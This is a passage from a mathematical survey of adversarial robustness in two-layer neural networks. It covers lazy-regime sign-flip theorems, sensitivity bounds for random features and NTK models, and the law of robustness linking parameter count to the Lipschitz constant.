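With probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the random start, one gradient step of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ then flips the sign of the output for every network in the lazy regime simultaneously. The theorem therefore holds for any training method, including adversarial training, that keeps the weights within the allowed distance, whether or not $x$ was a training example. It also holds if all of a lazy network's hidden weights are multiplied by the same positive constant, since this leaves the sign of the output unchanged.

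A corollary gives a lower bound on the robust error, the share of inputs for which the network errs at the input itself or somewhere within the allowed distance. For any data distribution on the unit sphere, with probability at least $1-10\gamma$, every lazy network has a robust error of at least 90%, even if its ordinary test error is close to zero. Wang and colleagues point out that this casts doubt on the assumption, in the convergence theorem for adversarial training by Gao and colleagues (2019), that a robust network exists near the random start.

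The width condition is hard to satisfy. At $d = 784$, the lower limit is about 8.8 million neurons, while $\exp(d^{0.24})$ is only about 140. If $C_4$ were 1, no width would satisfy both limits until $d$ reached about three million.

### Distance moved matters more than width

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using MNIST images at seven sizes from 5 by 5 to 28 by 28 pixels. The networks had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 neurons, and training stopped as soon as any neuron left the lazy regime. All networks had a test error below 1%. At every width, the gradient grew roughly like $\sqrt{d}$, and the relative perturbation needed to flip the label fell like $1/\sqrt{d}$. Lazy networks keep the random network's dependence on dimension because their weights stay close to their random start, whereas the weights of Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier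 had aligned with the data.

When the researchers raised $C_0$ from 10 to 40 at a width of 100,000, both the gradient and the smallest successful step size grew. The one-step attack therefore needed a longer perturbation to succeed, so the networks were more robust to it despite their larger gradients.

They then trained networks adversarially, pulling the weights back into the permitted region after each step, and attacked them with several gradient steps instead of one. With 1,000 neurons and $C_0 = 10$, robust accuracy fell sharply to zero once the perturbation was slightly longer than $5/\sqrt{d}$, which is 18% of the image's length at $d = 784$. Another experiment fixed the perturbation at 20% of the image's length and varied the width and the distance each neuron could move. Robust accuracy soon dropped to zero when that distance was below about $25/\sqrt{m}$, but just above this threshold,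 adversarial training produced networks that withstood every attack.

At a width of 1,000, this threshold is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's initial length. A rough calculation shows why such small movements can matter. If every neuron moves by $\sqrt{d/m}$ in the best direction for $x$, the output at $x$ grows to about $\sqrt{d}/2$. This is comparable to the size of the gradient, so reversing the output's sign requires a perturbation whose length is a constant fraction of the length of $x$. For $d = 784$, each neuron moves by $28/\sqrt{m}$, which is close to the observed threshold. This match comes from a single dimension and a very easy task, but it suggests that the theorem can stop applying to a network whose weights have barely changed.

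### Separating the random start from the fit

The output of a lazy network is approximately the starting function plus a correction that is linear in the weight changes. Wang and colleagues' theorem depends on the gradient of the starting function, which the designer can remove. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, do this by pairing every neuron with a copy that has the same hidden weights but the opposite output sign. The network's output and gradient are then zero everywhere at the start, but training can still make the paired neurons' weights differ. Any sensitivity after training must therefore come from the correction.

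Two linear models describe this correction. The random features model keeps the hidden weights $w_\ell$ fixed and fits only the output weights $\theta_\ell$. The NTK (neural tangent kernel) model instead fits a vector $\theta_\ell$ for each neuron, which stands for the change in its hidden weights:

$$f_{\mathrm{RF}}(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^m \theta_\ell\,\psi(w_\ell\cdot x), \qquad f_{\mathrm{NTK}}(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^m (\theta_\ell\cdot x)\,\psi'(w_\ell\cdot x).$$

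The first has $m$ parameters and the second has $md$.

*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, by Dohmatob and Bietti, compares both models with a fully trained network. The task is regression on unlimited noiseless data with standard Gaussian inputs and the target $f_\star(x) = x^\top B x - \mathrm{tr}(B)$, where $B$ is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The width and the input dimension grow in proportion. Dohmatob and Bietti divide the model's test error by the error of always predicting zero, and the model's average squared gradient by the target's.

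For full training, they use a network that sums the squares of $m$ neurons. Its hidden weights converge to the best approximation of $B$ by a matrix of rank $m$. If the eigenvalues of $B$ in descending order are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the relative sensitivity converges to

$$\frac{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_m^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_d^2},$$

and the relative test error to 1 minus this fraction. Any gain in accuracy therefore brings an equal loss of robustness. In random features models much wider than $d$, the two quantities again add up to 1, as they do in the NTK model when $B$ is a multiple of the identity.

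This trade-off arises because the average squared gradient of any centred quadratic function of Gaussian inputs is exactly twice its variance. A model that has learned 70% of the target's variance therefore has 70% of the target's sensitivity, and this adds to the 30% it has not learned to give 1. The model is never more sensitive than the target, and it is less sensitive only to the extent that it has failed to learn. For example, if the target depends equally on 1% of the input directions and the hidden weights have no preferred direction, even an extremely wide random features model learns only 1% of the target. A fully trained network learns all of it with $d/100$ neurons.

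Dohmatob and Bietti also state that adding the starting function back to the NTK model leaves the test error unchanged but adds the starting function's average squared gradient to the model's. This cannot hold as stated when $m \ge d$, because the test error is then zero, so both models equal the target and must have the same gradient. However, the paper reports simulations that match its formula. The fit can cancel the starting function by changing each hidden weight vector by minus half its initial value. This change is far outside the lazy regime, so the problem does not affect Wang and colleagues' theorem, in which the weights cannot move far enough to remove the random gradient.

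### The cost of fitting noise

With finitely many examples, a sufficiently large model can also fit the noise in their labels. *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) gives lower bounds on the resulting sensitivity. The inputs are uniform on the sphere of radius 1, and the labels contain noise, so even the best predictor has a squared error $\varepsilon^\star > 0$. Dohmatob says a model memorises the data if its training error is at most $\varepsilon^\star/2$. He measures sensitivity by the root mean square of the gradient along the sphere, taken over all inputs.

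The argument is simplest for a linear model $f(x) = w\cdot x$ with $n$ well below $d$. The training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so to fit labels $y_i$ of size 1, $w$ must have a component of about $y_i$ along each $x_i$. The gradient of $f$ is $w$ at every input, and by the Pythagorean theorem its norm is at least about $\sqrt{n}$.

For nonlinear models, Dohmatob combines two standard tools. Generalisation theory shows that a model whose norm is small compared with $\sqrt{n}$ has similar training and test errors. Memorising noise separates these errors, so it requires a large norm. The Poincaré inequality, which bounds a function's variance by its average squared gradient, then turns the large norm into a large gradient. Up to logarithmic factors, the bounds for models that memorise are as follows:

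- In random features models whose width is proportional to $d$, the average gradient is at least of order $\sqrt{n}$.
- In infinitely wide random features and NTK models with $n/d$ below 1, it is also at least of order $\sqrt{n}$.
- In NTK models with $m$ proportional to $d$ and at most of order $n$, it is at least of order $\sqrt{n/m}$.

For $n = 10{,}000$ and $d = m = 1{,}000$, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100 and $\sqrt{n/m}$ is only 3.2, because the NTK model has $d$ times as many parameters. The bounds apply to least-squares solutions, with or without a penalty on the parameters' size, and more generally to every combination of the functions $K(x_i, \cdot)$, where the kernel $K(x,x')$ is the dot product of the two inputs' features.

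In the infinitely wide case, the kernel is a function $\phi(x \cdot x')$ of the inputs' dot product. Two random inputs on the sphere have a dot product $u$ of size about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so for different inputs the kernel is close to $\phi(0) + \phi'(0)u$. If $\phi'(0)$ is not zero, the model resembles a linear one and has the same $\sqrt{n}$ scaling. Dohmatob's theorem requires $\phi'(0)$ to be nonzero, which holds for ReLU and tanh activations but not for the absolute value.

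His experiments on simulated data confirmed that sensitivity grows with these expressions, but also revealed sharp peaks in sensitivity. In an NTK model with $d = 50$ and $m = 40$, the unpenalised solution became extremely sensitive when $n$ reached 2,000, the number of parameters. Some activations produced a second peak at $n = m$. The test error peaked in the same places, and penalising the parameters' size removed the peaks from both curves. Near the peaks, the model can only just fit the labels and needs very large parameters to do so.

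### Why more random features do not help

Dohmatob's theorem for finite random features models assumes that $m$ is proportional to $d$, so it leaves open whether a much larger number of features would make the model smoother. Bombari and colleagues answer this for a fresh test input $z$, using the sensitivity

$$S(z) = \|z\|\,\|\nabla f(z)\|.$$

To first order, a perturbation of relative length $\rho$ changes the output by at most $\rho\,S(z)$. When outputs have size about 1, flipping the sign therefore takes a relative perturbation of about $1/S(z)$. Rescaling the inputs does not change $S$. A random linear function with outputs of size 1 has $S \approx \sqrt{d}$.

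For random features models that fit noisy labels, $S(z)$ is at least of order $n^{1/6}$ with high probability, however many features the model has. The theorem requires $m$ to exceed both $n$ and $d$ by logarithmic factors, and it requires $n$ to be below $d^{3/2}$ by a logarithmic factor. The activation must be smooth and have a nonzero average slope $\mathbb{E}[\psi'(X)]$ for a standard Gaussian $X$.

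The proof writes the gradient at $z$ as a $d \times n$ matrix times the vector of labels. The noise in the labels is independent of this matrix, so the gradient is at least about as long as the matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) times the standard deviation of the noise. The matrix is a product of two parts. One, which Bombari and colleagues call the interaction matrix, compares the derivatives of the features at $z$ with the features at the training inputs, and its norm is close to

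$$\mathbb{E}[\psi'(X)]^2\; m\sqrt{n/d}.$$

The other is the inverse of the training inputs' kernel matrix, which shrinks like $1/m$. The width cancels, and adding features changes nothing.

As the number of features grows, the model converges to the infinitely wide one, which has the same linear part as before. That part can adjust only $d$ directions, no matter how many parameters represent it. The exponent of $1/6$ reflects the worst case the theorem allows. When $n$ is at least of order $d$, the estimates in the proof put the noise's contribution to $S$ between $d/\sqrt{n}$ and $\sqrt{n}$, up to constants. At $n = d = 1{,}000$, both expressions are about 32, whereas $n^{1/6}$ is about 3.

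If the average slope is zero, as for $\psi(u) = u^2$, the interaction matrix is much smaller. In simulations with $d = 1{,}000$, the sensitivity of models with the hyperbolic tangent activation levelled off as the number of features grew. With the square activation, sensitivity was much lower and kept falling. The choice of activation made a similar difference on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

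### NTK models with even activations

An activation is even if $\psi(-u) = \psi(u)$. For NTK models with smooth even activations and twinned neurons, Bombari and colleagues prove an upper bound. If $m$ is at least of order $n$ and at most of order $d$, then with high probability

$$S(z) \le C \log m\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}, \qquad p = 2md.$$

The sensitivity therefore stays bounded once $p$ exceeds $nd$ by logarithmic factors. Up to these factors, this matches the law of robustness, a lower bound of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for models that fit noisy labels. The upper bound assumes only that the labels have size about 1, so it holds with or without noise.

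The kernel of a very wide NTK model is proportional to $(x\cdot x')\,\mathbb{E}[\psi'(w\cdot x)\,\psi'(w\cdot x')]$. If $\psi$ is even, its derivative is odd, and the expectation is zero for perpendicular inputs. The kernel's lowest-order term is then quadratic in $x\cdot x'$ instead of linear, so the mechanism behind the $\sqrt{n}$ bound is absent. Bombari and colleagues conjecture that some such symmetry is necessary. In their simulations of NTK models with the hyperbolic tangent, the sensitivity levelled off at about ten times its value for the square activation.

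Removing the linear part limits what the model can learn. An NTK model with an even activation has the same output at $x$ and $-x$, so it cannot learn a simple linear rule. The width condition also restricts the data, because it keeps $n$ at or below the order of $d$. CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and $d = 3{,}072$, would require far more neurons than the theorem permits.

A bounded $S$ also rules out small adversarial perturbations only where the output has size about 1, which may not hold at new inputs. One example is the infinitely wide model with $\psi(u) = u^2$, inputs of length 1 and random labels $\pm 1$. For $n$ up to about $d$, the fitted function is close to $\sum_i y_i (x_i\cdot x)^2$. At a new input, its size is about $\sqrt{3n}/d$ and its gradient has size about $2\sqrt{n/d}$. For $n = d = 1{,}000$, these are about 0.05 and 2. Although the gradient is small, a perturbation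 of length about $0.9/\sqrt{d}$, here 2.7% of the input's length, reverses the output's sign.

### Reconciling the bounds

Part of the apparent conflict between these papers comes from scaling. Dohmatob uses inputs of length 1 and Bombari and colleagues use length $\sqrt{d}$, but multiplying the gradient by the input's length removes the difference. (Dohmatob ignores the part of the gradient that points away from the sphere and averages over inputs, whereas Bombari and colleagues bound $S$ at a typical test input.)

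When $m$ is proportional to $d$, $\sqrt{n}$ and $\sqrt{nd/m}$ have the same order, so Dohmatob's theorem leaves open whether the sensitivity of a random features model falls with width. Bombari and colleagues show that it does not fall.

For finite NTK models, Dohmatob's lower bound $\sqrt{n/m}$ equals $\sqrt{nd/p}$ up to a constant, so it matches the upper bound for even activations. His $\sqrt{n}$ bound for infinite width applies to kernels with a linear part, and even activations give kernels without one. His abstract calls all his lower bounds tight, but he proves matching upper bounds only for random features. For activations such as the hyperbolic tangent, the plateau in the simulations suggests that $\sqrt{n/m}$ is too low in wide NTK models. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) still calls the robustness of NTK models that overfit their training data largely unexplored.

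Dohmatob and Bietti instead measure sensitivity relative to the gradient of the target. A quadratic target with variance 1 has an average squared gradient of 2, and Gaussian inputs have length about $\sqrt{d}$, so the target has $S \approx \sqrt{2d}$. A network that learns it perfectly has a relative sensitivity of 1 but is highly sensitive by Bombari and colleagues' measure. Sensitivity also depends on which directions are counted. Dohmatob's measure counts only the gradient along the sphere, which is zero when $B$ is a multiple of the identity because the target then depends only on the input's length.

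### Random perturbations, width and depth

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, try to resolve a disagreement about whether width helps or hurts robustness. They bound the average of $|\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta|$, where $\delta$ is a random point in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, so their results concern robustness to noise. In high dimensions, this average is about $0.8\,\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|/\sqrt{d}$, which at $d = 784$ is 3% of the value an adversary could achieve with a perturbation of the same length.

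For lazy ReLU networks with $t$ weight matrices and $o$ outputs, the bound depends on the variance of the initial weights. Under He initialisation, where the variance is two divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, the average change per unit of $\varepsilon$ is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{t^3 m}{d}}\;e^{-m/t^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}.$$

As the width grows, the first term rises until $m = t^3/2$ and then falls quickly towards zero, leaving only a constant. For ten layers, the peak is at 500 neurons. Zhu and colleagues describe the peak as a transition between under- and over-parameterised networks, but its position depends only on the depth, not on the number of training examples. Earlier bounds by Huang and colleagues (2021) and Wu and colleagues (2021) grew like $\sqrt{m}$. The new bound shows that this growth came from their method of proof, at least for networks much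 wider than $t^3$.

In a narrow network, more depth raises the bound, roughly like $t^{3/2}$, but once $m$ is much larger than $t^3$, depth hardly affects it. A third scheme, which Zhu and colleagues call NTK initialisation, behaves the same way. LeCun initialisation halves the variance of He initialisation and multiplies the bound by $(1/\sqrt{2})^{t-2}$. This shrinks the signal by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ in each layer, which rescales the initial network without moving its decision boundary, so depth only appears to help exponentially. Smaller initial weights could still help a trained network if training brings the outputs up to full size without adding a comparable gradient, but the bound does not establish this. Zhu and colleagues note that deep networks with this initialisation are hard to train.

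Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths from 2 to 10. At every depth, sensitivity to random perturbations first rose and then fell with width. The upper bound also rises and falls, but that alone would not prove that sensitivity does. Sensitivity increased with depth under He initialisation and decreased with depth under LeCun initialisation.

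They also considered two-layer networks outside the lazy regime, which start with such small weights that training changes them greatly relative to their initial size. For these networks, their bound falls steadily as width grows, and in the experiments they were less sensitive than lazy ones. But the theorem covers only the early part of training, when the outputs may still be tiny. In that case, a small gradient doesn't imply that the decision boundary is far away.

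The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Regime | Bound | Effect of width |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy two-layer ReLU network (Wang and colleagues) | Relative perturbation of at most 1/√d flips the sign | None within the permitted range |
| Fully trained, quadratic target, unlimited data (Dohmatob and Bietti) | Squared gradient relative to the target's equals the share of the target learned | Rises until the network has learned the target |
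| Random features, m proportional to d, noisy labels (Dohmatob) | Average gradient at least √n | Theorem cannot detect one |
| Random features, m well above n and d, noisy labels (Bombari and colleagues) | S at least n^(1/6) | None |
| Infinitely wide NTK with a linear part, n below d, noisy labels (Dohmatob) | Average gradient at least √n | Width is infinite |
| NTK, m proportional to d and at most of order n, noisy labels (Dohmatob) | Average gradient at least √(n/m) | Lower bound falls |
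| NTK, even activation, m between order n and order d (Bombari and colleagues) | S at most √(nd/p) | Upper bound falls |
| Lazy deep ReLU network, random perturbations (Zhu and colleagues) | Upper bound on the average change in output | Upper bound rises until m = t³/2, then falls to a constant |

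## Fitting noisy labels with few parameters: the law of robustness

In random features and NTK models, how much robustness a model loses by fitting noise depends on the activation and on how the model grows. The law of robustness also covers fully trained networks, and its lower bound depends mainly on the number of parameters. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured the first version in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020).

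### The conjecture for two-layer networks

Their data contain no pattern to learn. The $n$ inputs are uniform on the sphere of radius 1, or Gaussian with lengths close to 1, and each label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, whatever the input. They call such data generic. The network has $m$ neurons, any weights and constant terms, and any Lipschitz activation. According to the conjecture, with high probability over the data, every such network that fits all $n$ labels has a Lipschitz constant on the sphere of at least

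$$L \ge c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. For $n = 60{,}000$, the number of training images in MNIST, and $m = 600$, the square root is 10.

A less steep function, with a Lipschitz constant of 2, can fit all the labels. This is because random points on the sphere in high dimensions are about 1.4 apart, and with high probability no two are closer than 1 unless $n$ is enormous. If the conjecture is right, a network with too few neurons cannot represent such a function.

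The input dimension $d$ determines how small a network can be and still fit the data, although it does not appear in the bound. About $n/d$ neurons are enough to fit arbitrary labels (Baum, 1988). For $n = 60{,}000$ and $d = 784$, that is about 77 neurons, and the conjectured Lipschitz constant is then of order $\sqrt{d} = 28$. Reducing the Lipschitz constant to order 1 would take about one neuron per example, which is about $d$ times as many.

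Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj also conjectured that the whole trade-off is attainable, meaning that for any $m$ between the orders of $n/d$ and $n$, some activation allows a fit with a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{n/m}$.

They proved this at the wide end with one neuron per example:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n 10\,y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cdot x - 0.9).$$

Neuron $i$ is active only on inputs within about 26 degrees of $x_i$. In high dimensions these regions do not overlap, so at most one neuron is active at any input and the Lipschitz constant is at most 10.

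The narrow networks come from polynomials, the simplest of which is $f(x) = \sum_i y_i (x_i\cdot x)^2$. At a training input $x_j$, the term for $x_j$ gives the correct label. Each other term has size about $1/d$ and a random sign, so their total is about $\sqrt{n}/d$. This error is small when $n$ is well below $d^2$. The sum has $n$ terms, but it equals $x^\top M x$ for a single $d \times d$ matrix $M$, so diagonalizing $M$ gives a network of $d$ neurons that square their inputs. Its Lipschitz constant is of order $\sqrt{n/d}$, as conjectured for $m = d$.

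Between these extremes, each neuron in the construction handles $n/m$ examples with the same label, and the Lipschitz constant is at most of order $(n/m)\log d$. This bound falls as the width $m$ grows, but it is larger than the target rate of $\sqrt{n/m}$. With 100 examples per neuron, the bound is of order $100\log d$ instead of 10. A weight vector that responds to 100 examples has a length of about 10, and the number of such neurons active at the same input can reach about 100 times a logarithm.

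### Partial proofs and experiments

For general widths and sample sizes, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved the lower bound for a substitute for the Lipschitz constant $L$, the product of the output weight vector's length, the hidden weight matrix's operator norm and the activation's largest slope. If a network without constant terms fits generic data, this product is at least $\sqrt{n/m}$. But the product is only an upper bound on $L$ and doesn't account for which neurons are active together, so the result shows that the weights must be large, but not that the function must be steep.

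They proved a bound on $L$ itself that matches the conjecture when $n$ is of order $d$. A network with $m$ neurons depends on its input only through $m$ dot products, so its gradient always lies in the $m$-dimensional subspace that the hidden weight vectors span. Now pair each example labelled $+1$ with one labelled $-1$. The output has to fall by 2 along the segment between them, but typically only a fraction $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the segment's length lies in the subspace. The slope within the subspace must make up for this. Training could align the subspace with a few of the pairs, but when $n \ge d$ it cannot align it with most of them. The result is

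$$L \ge c\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}},$$

for any activation, even one that differs between neurons or depends on the data. The bound does not grow with $n$, and it says little about networks that are almost as wide as the input: for $d = 784$ and $m = 600$, the square root is only 1.1.

Polynomial activations of degree $q$ give a bound of order $\sqrt{n/d^{q-1}}$ at any width. This agrees with the conjecture when $m$ is of order $d^{q-1}$, about the number of neurons that can represent every polynomial of this kind. For neurons that square their inputs, the bound is stronger than the conjecture. Such a network has the form $f(x) = x^\top T x$, where $T$ has rank at most $m$, and

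$$\|T\| \ge c\,\frac{\sqrt{nd}}{m},$$

where $\|T\|$ is the operator norm. For $n = 60{,}000$, $d = 784$ and $m = 600$, the fraction is 11.4, compared with 10 in the conjecture.

The proof for squared neurons uses the matrix $S = \sum_i y_i\,x_i x_i^\top$. Since the labels are $\pm 1$, an exact fit means that the correlation $\sum_i y_i f(x_i)$, which is the trace of $TS$, equals $n$. The random signs make the terms of $S$ largely cancel, so its operator norm is only of order $\sqrt{n/d}$. The trace is at most $m\,\|T\|\,\|S\|$, so $\|T\|$ must be at least of order $n / (m\sqrt{n/d})$, which equals $\sqrt{nd}/m$. A small network can therefore hardly fit random labels and stay smooth.

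The experiments used ReLU networks with batch normalisation, trained on Gaussian inputs with random labels. The researchers kept only the networks that had memorised the labels and recorded the largest gradient across 1,000 new random inputs. With $n$ between 100 and 2,000, this gradient rose roughly linearly with $\sqrt{n/m}$. They then fixed $n$ at 10,000 and varied $d$ from 10 to 5,000. With $m = n$, the largest gradient stayed roughly constant, but with $m = 10n/d$ it grew linearly with $\sqrt{d}$.

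The largest gradient in a sample cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant, so its growth in the narrow networks is good evidence that those networks are steep. The flat curve for $m = n$ is weaker evidence that those networks are smooth, because 1,000 random points can easily miss the steepest place. The conjecture covers every network that fits the data, including smoother ones that training might never find.

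In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) has since proved the lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations.

### The universal law

In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a version for any family of functions with $p$ adjustable parameters, including neural networks with more than two layers, provided that the parameters are bounded and the output changes at a bounded rate when they change. Their theorem also needs two assumptions about the data.

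The labels, which lie between $-1$ and $1$, must contain noise. Let $g(x)$ be the average label at input $x$. The noise level is

$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - g(x))^2\bigr],$$

the mean squared error of the best possible predictor. Labels that are $\pm 1$ at random have $\sigma^2 = 1$. If the true label is a function of the input and 5% of the labels are flipped at random, $\sigma^2 = 0.19$. A model fits $\varepsilon$ below the noise level if its mean squared error on the training data is at most $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$. No predictor can achieve this on new data, so the model must have memorised some of the noise.

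The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that for some constant $c$, every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ and every $t \ge 0$ satisfy

$$\Pr\bigl(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\bigr) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right).$$

The values of $f$ therefore typically differ from their mean by only about $L\sqrt{c/d}$. For Gaussian inputs with lengths near 1, $c = 1$. If $d = 784$ and $L = 1$, this difference is about 0.036, and fewer than one input in three million gives a value more than 0.2 from the mean. Uniform distributions on the sphere and the solid cube also qualify, as do mixtures of isoperimetric distributions. The name isoperimetry comes from the equivalent geometric property that Daniely used for random convolutional networks.

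Under these assumptions, with high probability, every function in the family that fits $\varepsilon$ below the noise level satisfies

$$L \gtrsim \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the sign $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. For $n = 60{,}000$, $d = 784$ and $p = 1{,}000{,}000$, the square root is about 6.9. To bring it down to 1, a model would need $nd$ parameters, here 47 million.

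A two-layer network has about $p = md$ parameters, so the dimension cancels and the bound becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/m}$, the rate in the conjecture. For 600 neurons and 784 inputs, $p$ is about 470,000 and the square root is again 10. However, the universal law does not settle the original conjecture, because the conjecture allows weights of any size.

Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a self-contained proof with explicit constants. Let $\delta$ be the probability of failure, $W$ the diameter of the set of allowed parameters, and $J$ the largest rate at which the output changes with them, where $W$ and $J$ are at least 1. If $n\varepsilon^2 \ge 4096\ln(16/\delta)$, then

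$$L > \frac{\varepsilon}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,Q}}, \qquad Q = p\,\ln\frac{48WJ}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{16}{\delta}.$$

The constants are not optimised, and at the sizes above they make the bound useless. Even with $\varepsilon = 1$, $c = 1$ and the smallest possible $W$ and $J$, the bound guarantees only $L > 0.007$, whereas two examples with opposite labels at a distance of 1.4 imply $L \ge 1.4$. The law therefore gives a rate, and does not guarantee the figure of 6.9 for any actual model.

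### Why a smooth function cannot match the noise

The proof extends the argument for squared neurons. Write $z_i = y_i - g(x_i)$ for the noise in label $i$ and $h = f - g$ for the difference between the model and the best predictor. The training error is then

$$\frac1n\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2 = \frac1n\sum_i h(x_i)^2 \;-\; \frac2n\sum_i z_i h(x_i) \;+\; \frac1n\sum_i z_i^2 .$$

The last term is close to $\sigma^2$ and the first cannot be negative, so for the training error to be $\varepsilon$ below $\sigma^2$, the average of $z_i h(x_i)$ must be at least about $\varepsilon/2$. The predictor $g$ does not depend on the training sample, so its products with the noise average to almost zero. Therefore $f$ must correlate with the noise.

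Suppose first that somebody chose $f$ before seeing the data. Split $f(x_i)$ into its mean and the deviation from it. The mean contributes almost nothing to the correlation, because the noise averages out to almost zero. By isoperimetry, the deviation has size about $L\sqrt{c/d}$. Multiplying it by the noise gives $n$ independent terms with mean zero, whose average has size at most about $L\sqrt{c/(nd)}$. For $n = 60{,}000$, $d = 784$ and $c = L = 1$, that is about 0.00015, whereas a perfect fit to random labels requires an average of 1. Peter shows that the sum of these terms reaches a value $s$ with probability at most

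$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,s^2}{88\,c\,n\,L^2}\right).$$

Since $s$ has to be of order $n\varepsilon$, the exponent is of order $nd\varepsilon^2/(cL^2)$.

A trained model depends on the labels. Among enough candidate functions, one may match the noise by chance, so the proof has to count the candidates. A grid of at most $(48WJ/\varepsilon)^p$ functions can cover a family with $p$ bounded parameters, so that every function in the family is within $\varepsilon/16$ of a grid function at all inputs. If a model fits $\varepsilon$ below the noise level, the nearby grid function still fits $\varepsilon/2$ below it. The grid for a given $L$ contains only functions with Lipschitz constants up to $L$, so the probability bound applies to each of them.

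The probability that at least one grid function matches the noise is at most the number of grid functions times the probability that a single one does. This product is small when $p\ln(48WJ/\varepsilon)$ is below the exponent of order $nd\varepsilon^2/(cL^2)$. Solving for $L$ shows that if $L$ is well below $\varepsilon\sqrt{nd/p}$, up to a logarithmic factor, then almost certainly no function in the family with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits the data.

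The factor $d$ comes entirely from isoperimetry. If we know only that the outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, the deviations can have size 1 instead of $L/\sqrt{d}$, and the exponent is of order $n\varepsilon^2$. The same comparison then shows that any model, smooth or not, needs at least about $n\varepsilon^2$ parameters to fit below the noise level. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) makes this observation and also weakens the assumptions about the data. At this minimum number of parameters, the law gives a lower bound of about $\sqrt{d}$ on the Lipschitz constant. Reducing the bound to a constant takes $d$ times as many parameters.

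### A construction that matches the bound

Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the rate $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is attainable. Their construction uses only the first $s$ coordinates of each input. For random points on the unit sphere, this shrinks typical distances from about 1.4 to about $1.4\sqrt{s/d}$, and if $s$ is at least of order $\log n$, even the closest pair remains at a distance of order $\sqrt{s/d}$. The function has a small peak around each shortened training input, with height equal to the label and radius less than half the smallest distance. The peaks do not overlap, so the function fits every label, and its Lipschitz constant is of order $\sqrt{d/s}$.

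Each peak needs $s$ numbers for its position, so the function has about $p = ns$ parameters. Substituting $s = p/n$ turns $\sqrt{d/s}$ into $\sqrt{nd/p}$. With a million parameters and 60,000 examples, each peak has about 17 coordinates, and $\sqrt{784/17}$ is again roughly 6.9.

When $p$ is about $nd$, the peaks use all coordinates and the Lipschitz constant no longer grows with $n$ or $d$. This makes the function robust at the training examples. But a random point is about 1.4 away from every training example, so the function is zero at almost every new input and useless for prediction there.

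### Limits of the law

The lower bound requires label noise. If the labels follow a linear rule with a small slope, a linear model with $d$ parameters can fit any number of them without becoming steeper. Noisy labels don't force a model to be steep either, unless it fits them. The best predictor $g$ has a training error of about $\sigma^2$ and may be very smooth. Stopping the training early or penalising large weights can keep a model's training error near this value.

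The margin $\varepsilon$ also weakens the bound when the noise is mild. With 5% of labels flipped, a perfect fit has only $\varepsilon = 0.19$, which reduces the 6.9 to 1.3, ignoring constants. That is slightly less than the 1.4 required for any two points with opposite labels at a typical distance.

A model also has a large Lipschitz constant if it is steep in just one place, and it can be steep only near the noisy examples. For instance, if the true label is always $+1$, the model can output $+1$ everywhere except in a narrow spike around each mislabelled training example, and these spikes are far from a typical new input.

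Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, prove a law for the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead. They consider a finite class of classifiers and let $p$ be the logarithm of their number, which corresponds to the number of parameters and must be at least $n$. Suppose that even the best classifier in the class misclassifies a share $R^*$ of all inputs. With high probability, under a mild regularity condition on the classifiers, any of them whose training error is at most $R^* - \varepsilon$ has an average distance to the boundary of at most order

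$$\max\left\{\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\ \sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{d}}\right\}.$$

The spiked model can keep its average distance large only because it has enough parameters to place each spike precisely. With about as many parameters as examples, the average distance falls to order $1/\sqrt{d}$ for a fixed $\varepsilon$. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this distance grew with network width.

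However, when both classes are common, isoperimetry alone implies an average distance of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, for any number of parameters and with or without label noise. The theorem therefore adds most when one class is rare or when the inputs form separate clusters. Von Berg and colleagues say their framework extends to clustered inputs.

A model with enough parameters is not necessarily smooth. The law concerns what a family of functions can represent, and training may still produce a steep function even when the family contains smooth ones. Some models may have no smooth fit at all. For example, the random features models that Bombari and colleagues studied stay sensitive however many parameters they have.

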